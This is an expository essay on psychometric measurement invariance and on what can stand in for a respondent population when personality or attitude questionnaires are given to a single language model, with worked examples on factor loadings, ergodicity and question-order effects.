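# What plays the role of the respondent population when testing invariance for a single AI model

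## How invariance is tested in people, and what the respondents contribute

In psychology, education and survey research, a test has measurement invariance when it relates to the trait it measures in the same way in every group that takes it. The groups might be women and men, Koreans and Canadians, or the same people before and after a treatment. If invariance fails, a gap between two groups' scores may come from the test rather than the people. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues point out in their review *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (2023) that invariance makes the groups' scores comparable, but not necessarily equal.

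Psychologists developed tests of invariance using large samples of people. Researchers have recently begun to give personality inventories, attitude scales and moral questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They may want to know whether a new version of a model is more honest than the old one, or whether a model expresses less prejudice when the prompt mentions an audit. Testing such comparisons for invariance requires many respondents in each group, but a language model is one system. Researchers have not agreed on what should take the place of the respondents.

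### The measurement model

A test consists of items: questions, tasks or scenarios, each scored as a number. Behind the items stands a latent trait, an unobserved property such as extraversion or honesty. The usual model connects the two with a straight line:

$$x_{ij} = \tau_j + \lambda_j\,\xi_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the score of respondent $i$ on item $j$, and $\xi_i$ is their level of the trait. The intercept $\tau_j$ is the expected score on the item when the trait is zero. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how much the expected score changes when the trait rises by one unit. The last term is noise, which covers everything else that affected the answer. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, explain the model as an ordinary regression with one line per item, where the intercept is the line's height at zero and the loading is its slope.

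Nobody observes the trait, the horizontal axis of this regression, so analysts recover the slopes (the loadings) from how answers to different items vary together across respondents. The trait's unit is arbitrary, so they can set its variance to 1. The model then implies that the covariance between any two items equals the product of their loadings. Three items with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have covariances of 0.56 (items 1 and 2), 0.48 (items 1 and 3) and 0.42 (items 2 and 3). An analyst who knows only those covariances can recover the loading of item 1, because 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of 0.8. Real analyses use more items and look for the best overall fit, but they also estimate the loadings from the covariances.

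Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, stated the definition of invariance that later work builds on, crediting it to Mellenbergh. With $F$ for the distribution of scores and $g$ for the group, a test is invariant if

$$F(x \mid \xi, g) = F(x \mid \xi)$$

for every combination of score, trait level and group. Once we know someone's trait level, learning their group tells us nothing more about how they will answer. Two equally extraverted people have the same chance of ticking "agree strongly" whichever group they belong to.

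Meredith begins with a "parent population of individuals" for whom the test is appropriate, and forms the groups by selecting from it. He also assumes that scores still vary among respondents with the same trait level. These assumptions hardly need stating for people. But a language model has no parent population, and if it is set to give its most probable answer every time, its scores don't vary at a fixed trait level.

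### Four levels, tested in order

Researchers cannot check a whole distribution at every trait level, so they test an ordered set of weaker conditions. The table follows the summary by Leitgöb and colleagues.

| Level | What is equal across groups | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go with which traits | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The above, and the loadings | How the trait relates to other variables (covariances, unstandardised regression slopes) |
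| Scalar | The above, and the intercepts | Group averages on the trait as well |
| Strict | The above, and the variance of the noise | The same as under scalar invariance |

Unequal loadings mean that the groups' scores are in different units. Wu and colleagues imagine an item with a loading of 1.0 among American students and 0.5 among Japanese students, with both intercepts at zero. A score of 2 on the item stands for a trait level of 2 in the United States and 4 in Japan. Unequal intercepts mean that the scale starts at a different point in each group, which is why comparing averages requires scalar invariance. Psychometricians who examine items one at a time call either failure differential item functioning, meaning that respondents at the same trait level get different expected scores because of their group.

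The value of the strict level is disputed. Leitgöb and colleagues report that most applied researchers skip it because it has no direct consequence for comparing averages. Meredith was concerned with selection, where equally qualified applicants from two groups have different chances of clearing a cut-off if scores scatter more widely in one group. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that neither scalar nor strict invariance is enough for comparing two individuals by their total scores. The groups must also have equal trait averages, and the trait must account for the same share of the variance in total scores in each group, for people from different groups with the same total to have the same expected trait level. This result deserves more attention in AI evaluation than it gets, because comparing two models seems much more like comparing two individuals than comparing two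 group averages.

The standard procedure is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The analyst decides in advance which items belong to which trait and fits that model to all groups at once, letting each group have its own loadings and intercepts. If the fit is acceptable, configural invariance holds. Next the analyst forces the loadings to be equal across groups and fits the model again, then does the same with the intercepts and sometimes with the noise variances. Each added constraint can only worsen the fit, so the analyst checks how much worse it gets. If it worsens too much, the analyst may stop there, or let the parameters of the offending items differ across groups and claim partial invariance. A common but contested rule says that two items with equal loadings and intercepts are enough for partial invariance.

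Judging "how much" has turned out to be harder than it sounds. The oldest measure is the chi-square statistic, which multiplies the discrepancy between the model and the data by the number of respondents minus one. With a large enough sample it rejects a model over trifles. Two other measures are now standard, the comparative fit index (CFI) and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA). For a single group,

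$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - df}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}, \qquad \text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 - df}{df\,(N-1)}}$$

where $df$ counts the ways in which the data could have contradicted the model, $N$ is the number of respondents, and the subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which the items have nothing to do with one another. Negative differences count as zero. CFI is 1 for a perfect fit, and RMSEA is 0. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, use the customary thresholds: a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06. For the steps up the ladder, the common rule is that a level fails if CFI drops by more than about 0.01 from the level below, a cut-off that Cheung and Rensvold derived from simulations in 2002.

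Wu and colleagues show how much the result depends on the choice of rule. They compared seven countries, in all 21 possible pairs, on a 1999 international mathematics test for eighth-graders, with between 945 and 1,887 students per pair. At the metric step, the chi-square test would have rejected invariance for 19 pairs, while requiring only that CFI exceed 0.90 would have passed all 21. Under the rule about the drop in CFI, 19 pairs passed at the metric step but only 7 at the scalar step. All 7 were pairs that the study had classed as culturally similar, such as Australia and New Zealand, and none of the 12 cross-cultural pairs passed. Equal intercepts, which a ranking of countries requires, seem harder to achieve than equal loadings.

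The 0.01 limit is a convention. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, simulated data that violated invariance and found that a much stricter limit of 0.002 generally worked well. *Psychometric properties and population norms of the Brief Symptom Inventory-18*, a study of a representative German sample, reports results across gender that meet either limit, with a configural CFI of 0.988, an RMSEA of 0.036, and no later change in CFI above 0.001. In practice, researchers tend to be more lenient. In *Personal Recovery in the General Population*, which compares people with and without a history of common mental disorders, CFI fell by 0.011 at the scalar step, but the researchers accepted scalar invariance because their other indices looked acceptable.

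### One shifted item

The scalar step tests for unequal intercepts, as in the following example. Suppose two groups, A and B, answer a four-item extraversion scale from 1 to 5. The groups have identical distributions of extraversion, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7 in both groups. Every intercept is 3.0 except that of item 4 in group B, which is 3.4, perhaps because the item mentions parties and people in group B go to parties out of duty.

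Sočan gives the expected total score as the sum of the intercepts plus the trait mean times the sum of the loadings. This is 12.0 + 0 × 2.8 = 12.0 for group A and 12.4 + 0 × 2.8 = 12.4 for group B. Group B therefore looks more extraverted by 0.4 points, or 0.1 points per item on average. A researcher who assumed scalar invariance would divide this gap by 2.8 and conclude that group B is 0.14 standard deviations more extraverted, although the true difference is zero. The same error can also hide a real difference. If group B had been 0.14 standard deviations less extraverted, the two totals would have been the same.

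The metric step does not detect the shifted intercept, because the shift leaves every covariance unchanged. The scalar step does detect it, because once the intercepts have to be equal, the model can explain group B's higher score only by a higher trait level. A trait difference of 0.14 predicts a rise of roughly 0.1 on each of the four items, but the data have no rise on three of them and a rise of 0.4 on the fourth.

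The scalar step can detect items that are inconsistent with the others, but not a shift in intercepts that all the items share in proportion to their loadings. If group B's intercepts had risen this way on all four items, its averages would look exactly like those of a group with more of the trait, and no fit index could distinguish the two cases. A prompt that nudges a language model towards flattering answers across a whole questionnaire might produce something close to such a shift.

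### Groups are not respondents

Groups and respondents are easy to confuse in this procedure. The groups are the conditions across which the researcher tests invariance, and the respondents are the cases within each group. Each respondent has one row in the data table, and the analyst estimates the loadings from the differences among respondents. The distinction is clear in the mathematics study, where the countries are the groups and the students are the respondents.

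With language models, it is easy to confuse the groups with the rows of the data, because the same kind of thing can serve as either. One researcher might compare two wordings of a prompt as the groups and use a hundred invented characters, all played by the model, as the rows. Another might compare two versions of the model and use a hundred wordings as the rows. Both could report that a test "is invariant for the model", but they would be making largely unrelated claims. A study therefore has to specify its rows as well as its groups, and the rows have to meet some conditions.

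The respondents have to differ in the trait. The covariance between items $j$ and $k$ is $\lambda_j \lambda_k \varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the variance of the trait among the respondents. The calculation above set $\varphi$ to 1. If $\varphi$ is 0, all the covariances are 0 and the formula for the first loading becomes 0 × 0 / 0. A loading of 0.8 then fits the data exactly as well as a loading of 5 or −3. The item averages don't help, because each equals $\tau_j$ plus the product of $\lambda_j$ and the trait mean, which gives one equation for two unknowns. Adding a second group with a different trait level doesn't solve the problem either. The differences between the two groups' averages would give the relative sizes of the loadings if each item's intercept were the same in both groups, but that is what the analyst is trying to test.

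A trait that varies only slightly is nearly as bad. With a variance of 0.01, the covariance of 0.56 shrinks to 0.0056, which is hard to tell from chance without a very large sample. CFI also becomes erratic, because the baseline model, which treats the items as unrelated, now fits almost perfectly and the index divides one small number by another. This problem occurs in practice with language models. When Sühr, Samadi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a personality inventory without assigning them a character to play, most of the answers did not vary at all, which ruled out a factor analysis.

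Respondents also have to be independent of one another, because the chi-square statistic treats each row as a separate observation. If each of 100 completed questionnaires appears ten times in the data, the covariances and the discrepancy stay the same, but a chi-square of 20 becomes about 202, and a model that fitted comfortably may now fail. Survey researchers worry about this when they sample several pupils from one classroom. Those who study language models ought to worry more, because extra rows cost almost nothing and researchers can add as many as their budget allows.

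Finally, the respondents within a group must produce their answers in a shared way, since the factor model gives each group a single set of loadings and intercepts. Meredith analysed twelve cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. When he pooled the sexes, he could improve the fit by adding a fourth factor to the three that theory predicted. This factor could have been mistaken for another ability, but it made sense only as a sign of the difference between the sexes. He also warns that invariance between men and women does not show what will happen if someone then divides each sex by age. A table whose rows come from two unlike families of language models could produce a spurious factor in the same way, and the researcher would have less theory to help recognise it.

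### How one model fills many rows

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random. The draw depends on the temperature setting. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. A number called the seed starts the random generator, so a new seed gives a new draw. The easiest way to get many rows of data is therefore to ask the same question again. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) describes a typical design in which nine models took seven psychological instruments, five times each in Chinese and five times each in English.

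The 45 rows per language that pooling the models would give should not be counted as 45 respondents, because five runs of one model are much more alike than runs of different models. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separate repetitions from models. They had language models rate words repeatedly and split the variance of the ratings into four parts: what the models agree on about a word, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's particular reaction to a particular word, and a remainder. The particular reactions made up 16.9% of the variance on average. This design treats the model as the individual and repeated runs mostly as a source of noise. That seems natural, since nothing about the model changes between two draws from the same prompt.

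Changing the prompt produces another kind of variation. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They ran everything with five seeds, and they also rephrased the items, reversed the order of the answer options, and replaced the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark. Most models kept at least three quarters of their answers when the punctuation changed, but reversing the options had a much larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, then kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism inventory, although such a reversal barely affects people. Prompt wordings can therefore supply plenty of variance, but it may not be variance in sexism. It could also come from response bias, a tendency to favour an option or one end of the scale whatever the item says. For example, a model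 that favours whichever option comes first will change its answers when the order changes.

To use personas, the researcher puts a description of a person into the prompt, tells the model to answer as that person, and repeats this with a hundred or more descriptions. The answers now differ in ways that at least resemble differences between people. But Jung and colleagues observe that the results may depend on which descriptions the researcher chose.

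The remaining source of rows is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during or after training, and each checkpoint can take the test as a separate respondent, so the respondent itself changes from row to row. However, successive checkpoints are closely related, and so are many models with different names. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a handful of originals. The number of independent respondents in such a list must be far smaller than 4,500, but nobody can determine it from the list alone.

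### Individual or population?

Sühr and colleagues asked in 2023 whether GPT-4 is a single individual whose answers to the same prompt vary somewhat, or whether the probability distribution it produces for a given prompt is a population from which each answer draws one member. They found both views in the literature, with no settled argument for either, and tried each in their own experiments. In their 2026 paper, they leave room for "something else" and ask researchers to justify their choice instead of making it ad hoc, because a measuring instrument must be calibrated on a defined population.

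Jung and colleagues treated each model as an individual because most people who give questionnaires to language models already do. They left out factor analysis and the usual coefficient of internal consistency, arguing that both need a proper sample of individuals and that nobody knows how to draw one from language models. Without factor analysis there are no loadings or intercepts to compare, so the sequence of invariance tests can't be run either. Researchers who treat a model as a population can run every test in the sequence, but their loadings describe how simulated characters or random draws differ from one another. They need a further argument to draw conclusions about a trait of the model itself.

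Even if the model is treated as one individual, it can supply more than one row of data. A person who fills in the same questionnaire on a hundred evenings produces a hundred rows, and psychologists have long analysed such records. One person's answers may vary together over time in a different pattern from the one found across people.

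## One person asked the same question many times

Psychologists faced the problem of the single respondent long before anyone gave a language model a questionnaire. The standard theory of test scores splits each score into a true score and an error. This requires a probability of each answer for each person, although most people take a test only once. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, traces how the theory arrived at these probabilities.

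The idea of random error came from astronomy. Someone who measures a planet's position many times gets readings that scatter around the true position. If the errors are accidental, they go in both directions equally often, so the average of the readings is a good estimate. In 1888 Francis Ysidro Edgeworth suggested treating the marks that examiners give to a student's essay in the same way. But while repeated measurement doesn't change a planet, a person who answers a question again may remember the first answer, be bored, or have thought about the question since.

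### Mr Brown

Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick got round this in their 1968 textbook with a thought experiment borrowed from Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks a Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, washes his brain, and asks him again. Mr Brown is not sure what he thinks, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. After many rounds, the proportion of yes answers estimates his probability of saying yes, and this probability is his true score on the question. In symbols, if $X_i$ is the score of person $i$ on any one round,

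$$t_i = E(X_i), \qquad e_i = X_i - t_i$$

where $E$ stands for the average over endless rounds, $t_i$ is the true score and $e_i$ is the error.

The astronomer assumes that errors average out, which may be false. Lord and Novick make it true by definition, because they define the true score as the average, and deviations from an average always sum to zero. Borsboom complains that this makes the theory a tautology. He also warns against confusing the true score with the trait. Suppose that Mr Brown dislikes the United Nations but says yes nine times in ten to please the interviewer, so his true score is 0.9. Erasing his memory removes only the influence of earlier answers, so any response bias remains in the true score.

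The thought experiment also doesn't give Mr Brown a reliability. Reliability is the share of observed-score variance that comes from differences in true scores. If true scores in a population have a variance of 4 and errors have a variance of 1, reliability is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Mr Brown has only one true score, so his true-score variance is 0 and the formula gives 0 / (0 + 1) = 0. The result would still be 0 if his answers varied less.

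Borsboom also points out that the brainwashing has to return Mr Brown to the same moment as well as the same state of memory. Otherwise the theory could not handle change, which it treats as the difference between a person's true scores at two times. So asking him a hundred times with brainwashing in between is quite different from asking him on a hundred evenings, over which he reads the news, sleeps badly and perhaps changes his mind. In 1966 William Rozeboom proposed a variant that makes this clearer, in which a very large number of replicas of the person are each tested once. Researchers do something very close to this when they sample from a language model.

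### Two readings of a probability

Suppose people at John's level of intelligence have a 0.7 probability of getting a certain item right. In *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, Holland (1990) distinguishes two things this might mean.

On the "stochastic subject" reading, the randomness is inside John. Each time he sees the item as if for the first time, he has a 0.7 chance of getting it right. In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, Rasch assumed that every person has a probability of this kind for every item. His formula multiplies the person's ability by the item's easiness to get $\lambda$, and the probability of a correct answer is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. An ability of 2 and an easiness of 1.5 give a $\lambda$ of 3 and a probability of 0.75.

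On the random sampling reading, some people at John's level always get the item right and the others always get it wrong. The 0.7 is the chance of drawing someone who always gets it right, and nothing inside John is random. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden note in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that factor analysts usually take this view. They give the example of Meredith's work on invariance, in which the randomness comes from sampling from a parent population.

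One administration of a test can't tell the two readings apart, since both predict that about 700 of 1,000 people at John's level will answer correctly. A second administration would separate them, but only if it followed a brainwashing:

| Expected results for 1,000 people | Right twice | Right once | Wrong twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every person has a 0.7 chance | 490 | 420 | 90 |
| 70% are always right, 30% always wrong | 700 | 0 | 300 |

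To move between the readings, psychologists have to assume that the measurement model has the same form within each person as across people. Jules Ellis and Arnold van den Wollenberg named this assumption local homogeneity in 1993 and showed that it doesn't follow from the other assumptions of latent trait models. Borsboom and colleagues call the connection between the two levels "little more than an article of faith" and add that nobody can test local homogeneity in people, because it concerns what would happen after a brainwashing.

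### Differences between people and causes inside one person

Borsboom and colleagues argue that a factor model fitted to many people's scores does not support the common explanation that Einstein did well on reasoning problems because he was so intelligent. A cause has to vary with its effect. In a model of people tested once, intelligence varies across people, but Einstein's own level is constant, so it can't vary with his performance.

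The reply that Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent can draw only on data about other people who scored lower, such as John. It therefore means that the score would have been lower if the researcher had drawn John instead of Einstein. This is a sound claim about the difference between two people, but it doesn't explain what produced Einstein's answers. When Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, they describe him perceiving the numbers, holding them in working memory, trying out rules and remembering Fibonacci, but they don't include general intelligence as a step.

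Height works in the same way whether it varies within one person or between two, so a person in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as someone taller. Psychological traits might work like this too, but it would have to be shown for each trait. In simulations by Peter Molenaar and others, each artificial person had their own factor structure, with one factor for some and two or more for others. A model with one or two factors still fitted the data across people very well, even when most of the individuals had a different structure. Good fit across people is therefore weak evidence about the structure of any one person.

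Borsboom and colleagues sort traits into three kinds. A trait is locally homogeneous if the same factor structure describes each person over time and people at one time, which they think possible for moods and arousal. It is locally heterogeneous if people have different structures over time. It is locally irrelevant if it differs between people but barely changes within any one person. If one person were measured repeatedly on a locally irrelevant trait, the variation in their scores would be almost entirely noise, and the items would be nearly uncorrelated over time. No amount of data on that person would reveal the trait's factor structure, even though the differences between people are real. Many of the properties that developers want to measure in a language model, such as honesty, seem likely to be locally irrelevant as long as the model's weights stay fixed.

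### Ergodicity, with three typists

Molenaar's 2004 manifesto for the study of individuals set out when results across people carry over to each person. The condition is ergodicity, a term from thermodynamics. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, break it down into two requirements:

- Stationarity: the means, variances and covariances of a person's scores do not change over time.
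- Homogeneity: these quantities are the same for everyone, including the mean.

The second requirement rules out any stable difference between people. If everybody has the same mean over time, nobody can be consistently more extraverted than anybody else. Nearly every trait that personality tests measure is a stable difference of this kind, so it violates ergodicity by definition. Molenaar and Campbell conclude in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that analyses across people rarely apply to the individual.

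Typing is a simple example of what can go wrong. People who type faster usually make fewer errors because they are better typists, but any one person makes more errors when forced to type faster (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024, *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*). The invented figures below give speed in words per minute, followed by the percentage of words typed correctly.

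| | Relaxed session | Normal session | Hurried session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 38, 91 | 40, 90 | 42, 89 |
| Ben | 48, 94 | 50, 93 | 52, 92 |
| Cleo | 58, 97 | 60, 96 | 62, 95 |

Speed and accuracy rise together in each column, with a correlation of +1, but accuracy falls as speed rises in each row, with a correlation of −1. Pooling all nine cells gives a correlation of 0.87, because the differences between typists are much larger than the differences between sessions. An analyst couldn't tell from this pooled correlation that the relationship is reversed within each of the three typists. The same thing could happen in a table that pools several runs of several language models.

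Two latent traits generate these numbers exactly. Let $a$ be typing ability, equal to −1 for Ana, 0 for Ben and 1 for Cleo, and let $h$ be haste, equal to −1, 0 and 1 in the three sessions. Then

$$\text{speed} = 50 + 10a + 2h, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 93 + 3a - h.$$

A researcher who studies a single session sees only ability vary and finds a factor whose loadings have the same sign. Another who studies only Ana sees only haste vary and finds a factor whose loadings have opposite signs. Both might call their factor "typing skill". The test works the same way for everyone, since the intercepts and loadings in the two equations are the same for every typist and every session. The researchers find different factors because different traits vary in their data.

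### Invariance within and between individuals

The typing example satisfies measurement invariance but not ergodicity. Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014) work out this distinction in general in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*. They start from the definition of invariance that Meredith took from Mellenbergh, and note that it does not restrict what the groups are. A researcher can divide a population into smaller and smaller groups until each group is a single person. Occasions can serve as groups too. For instance, a bad mood might bias a questionnaire about how agreeable someone feels today by lowering their answers even when they feel just as agreeable as yesterday.

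For person $i$ on occasion $t$, Adolf and colleagues write the item scores as

$$y_{it} = \tau_{it} + \Lambda_{it}\,\eta_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

which is the earlier factor model with a subscript for time and with room for several items and traits at once. The intercepts $\tau$ and loadings $\Lambda$ may at first differ for every person and every occasion. A second equation describes how the traits themselves develop:

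$$\eta_{it} = \alpha_{it} + B_{it}\,\eta_{i,t-1} + \zeta_{it}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the intercept of this second equation and is added on every occasion, $B$ determines how much of the previous state carries over, and $\zeta$ is whatever is new on the current occasion.

Invariance over time within a person means the intercepts, loadings and noise variances in the first equation stay the same from one occasion to the next. Invariance over people means they are the same for everyone on a given occasion. If both hold, the test works the same way for every person on every occasion, but people may still differ in the second equation. One may be more agreeable on average, another more changeable, and a third slower to recover from a bad day. Ergodicity also requires the second equation to be the same for everyone.

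This seems a much more sensible target for language models than ergodicity. An evaluator comparing two models' honesty hopes that they may differ in it, and needs only the first equation to be the same for both. But testing this requires data in which the traits vary. If Ana were the only typist, nobody could learn from her sessions that speed has a loading of 10 on ability.

### A hundred days of testing

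Researchers can test the same people on many days, though they can't erase their memory of earlier tests. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the most thorough attempts. In the COGITO study, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 worked on nine cognitive tasks on about 100 days each, over an average of 197 days. The tasks covered perceptual speed, episodic memory and working memory, each with verbal, numerical and spatial material. Participants earned between 1,450 and 1,950 euros, and only 19 of the 120 who completed the first round of tests dropped out.

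The researchers computed a correlation matrix of the nine tasks for each person across days and compared these with the matrices across people. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the information lost when one distribution stands in for another. The individual structures differed from one another and deviated greatly from the structure across people. Working memory accounted for the largest share of the common variance at both levels. But the general factor, the tendency for scores on all the tasks to be high or low together, was much weaker across one person's days than across people.

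Schmiedek and colleagues mention influences such as genetic variants, which differ between people but never change within one, and the weather, which changes from day to day but is the same for everyone in a town. Motivation varies both between people and within one person over time. There is no reason why such a mixture of influences should produce the same correlations between people as within one person.

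The study also gives an idea of how much the missing brainwashing matters. The perceptual speed tasks correlated 0.58 with the matching part of an established paper-and-pencil intelligence test before the hundred days, and 0.28 afterwards. For working memory and reasoning, the correlations fell from between 0.82 and 0.96, depending on how long the material stayed on the screen, to between 0.50 and 0.68. Those for episodic memory did not change significantly. Months of practice had apparently altered what some of the tasks measured, so part of the variation over time may reflect a change in the test rather than in the person. The researchers therefore included the scores from after practice in their comparison.

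Personality research supports the same conclusion. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Peter Borkenau and Fritz Ostendorf, which found that the five-factor structure of personality across people differed substantially from the structures within individuals.

### In defence of comparing people

Models of differences between people are still useful. Borsboom and colleagues defend the claim that, in populations, differences in a trait cause differences in test scores, because the two go together, the trait difference comes first, and the score difference would not occur without it. Schmiedek and colleagues acknowledge that the general factor of intelligence predicts education, occupational success, health and mortality, whether or not it does anything inside a person. A trait that exists only as a difference between people may be all a researcher needs to compare group averages, which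 is what invariance testing was designed for.

In 2015, the philosopher of science Naftali Weinberger argued that if a latent trait is a cause at all, it must be a cause within individuals, so Borsboom and colleagues cannot accept causation between people while denying it within them. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits Weinberger with clarifying the status of causal claims in these models and spelling out the strong assumptions behind their use. If Weinberger is right, researchers who interpret a factor as a cause are committed to a claim about individuals that they cannot check with their data.

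Borsboom and Haslbeck offer the most practical defence. They accept that statistical results do not transfer directly between the group level and the individual level, but point out that scientists have learned a great deal about individuals by comparing people. The evidence that smoking causes cancer rests largely on such comparisons. They explain that scientists can use a theory to connect the two levels. For example, a theory of typing might hold that skill makes people both faster and more accurate, while hurrying makes them faster but less accurate. It would predict that speed and accuracy correlate positively across people and negatively within each person. Data at either level can then rule out theories that predict something else. They admit that this inference is weaker than inferring the individual's structure directly from the group's. It also requires a theory precise enough to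 yield predictions at both levels, and hardly anyone has proposed one for language models.

### Erasing a language model's memory

Lord and Novick had to imagine the brainwashing, but researchers routinely do the equivalent with a language model by putting each item to it in a fresh conversation, with no memory of earlier answers. As long as the weights, the prompt and the settings stay the same, each call starts from exactly the same state. Researchers can therefore estimate the model's equivalent of Mr Brown's probability, and more calls make the estimate more precise. With a thousand calls, the estimate of a probability of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.014.

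This also makes Holland's two readings testable. A researcher could take many language models or personas that seem to have the same level of a trait and ask each one the same item repeatedly. The results would show whether they all have the same probability of agreeing, or whether some nearly always agree and others nearly always refuse. But the answer depends partly on the temperature setting. At zero, each model should give a fixed answer, so only the choice of model is random, while higher temperatures add randomness within each model. The researcher can therefore switch between the two readings by changing the temperature, whereas for people they are rival accounts of human nature.

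Perfect erasure also removes the covariance needed to estimate loadings. A person's scores vary together from day to day partly because the person has good and bad days, but a model restored to the same state before every question has no such variation. What it learned in training is the same in every call, much as Ana's typing ability is the same in every session. Calls with an identical prompt therefore differ only through the random draw, and answers drawn separately don't covary. The researcher could let the conversation run on so that the model's state changes between questions, but then earlier answers would influence later ones, which the brainwashing was meant to prevent. Otherwise, the researcher has to vary something else, such as the prompt.

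A fixed language model therefore meets stationarity, the first of Molenaar's two requirements, almost automatically. The other, homogeneity, is a claim about several respondents, so a million calls to one model provide no evidence for it. They also provide no evidence for the weaker condition that Adolf and colleagues describe, under which models may differ in a trait as long as the items relate to it in the same way. Testing this condition across models requires more than one model, and the trait must vary among each model's rows.

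## Repeated samples from one prompt: a survey audit of models that return probabilities

Suppose a researcher gives a language model a 68-item questionnaire, one item per call, and repeats this a thousand times with the same prompt. The resulting table has a thousand rows, a respectable sample size for a survey of people, but it holds no information about how the items relate to one another, so the researcher can't use it to test any level of invariance.

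### Why separate calls produce no factor

With the model, prompt and settings fixed, each item $j$ has a fixed probability distribution $p_j$ over its answer options, and separate calls draw from these distributions independently. The probability of a whole row is therefore the product of the probabilities of its answers:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_J) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} p_j(x_j) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_k) = 0 \ \text{ for } j \neq k$$

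If the model agrees with item 1 with probability 0.7 and with item 2 with probability 0.6, it agrees with both in 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of the rows. The covariance of two yes-or-no items is the probability of agreeing with both minus the product of the separate probabilities, which here is 0.42 − 0.42 = 0. The same holds for every other pair, so the covariance matrix is diagonal.

The rows of such a table are arbitrary, so the researcher could pair the first answer to item 1 with the five-hundredth answer to item 2 without losing any information. Shuffling one column of a human survey would destroy that item's correlations with the others, because each row holds one person's answers.

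The factor model's covariance between two items, $\lambda_j \lambda_k \varphi$, can be zero for every pair only if the trait does not vary or at most one item has a nonzero loading. Either way, no common factor links the items, so there is no shared factor structure to test, even for configural invariance. Two prompts or two versions of a model would both give diagonal covariance matrices, but this similarity is not evidence of invariance, because any set of independent variables gives a diagonal matrix.

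A real table will still contain some correlations by chance. With 100 rows, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.1. A 68-item questionnaire has 2,278 pairs of items, so about 114 will look significant at the 5% level. Exploratory factor analysis will extract factors from this noise if the researcher asks for them, and a second batch of calls will give different ones. Raising the temperature doesn't help, because spreading each item's answers over more options changes only the diagonal of the covariance matrix. Correlations could also arise by accident, for instance if the researcher reuses one seed for all the items in a row or the provider updates the model halfway through the run.

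### What a shared conversation adds

Many studies don't use separate calls. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, distinguish "single-item" presentation, which means separate calls, from two alternatives. In sequential presentation, the questions follow one another in a single conversation. In battery presentation, one prompt contains all the questions and the model answers them in one response. Under both alternatives, each answer becomes part of the text from which the model generates the next one. The probability of two answers is then

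$$P(x_1, x_2) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)$$

and the items will usually covary if the second answer depends on the first.

This dependence need not involve a trait. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, analyses a simple mechanism for yes-or-no questions in which the model repeats its first answer with probability $r$ and otherwise answers the second question as if it stood alone. The covariance between the two answers is $r\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a yes to the first question, even if the questions are unrelated. With the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 from above and $r = 0.5$, the model says yes to both questions 56% of the time and the covariance is 0.105.

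Copying can even produce the correlations expected of a good questionnaire. Suppose all items have the same answer distribution, and at every later item the model repeats its answer to item 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise answers independently. Item 1 then correlates 0.8 with each of the other items, which correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with one another. A one-factor model reproduces these correlations exactly, with a loading of 1 for item 1 and 0.8 for the rest, however many items there are. The factor that looks like a trait is the answer to item 1, which the software drew at random at the start of each conversation.

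There is some evidence that models behave a little like this. *CAPE* (2025) reports that keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made a model's answers to personality items more consistent, because the earlier items served as examples for later ones. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) suspect, but have not tested, that a model which picks a 4 for positive statements early on tends to reuse it for items with similar wording. They did find that subscale scores shifted by standardised differences of 0.24 to 0.35 when they split a 68-item survey into one call per questionnaire for five models. With twelve calls, one per subscale, the shift reached 1.26 for Llama 4 Maverick.

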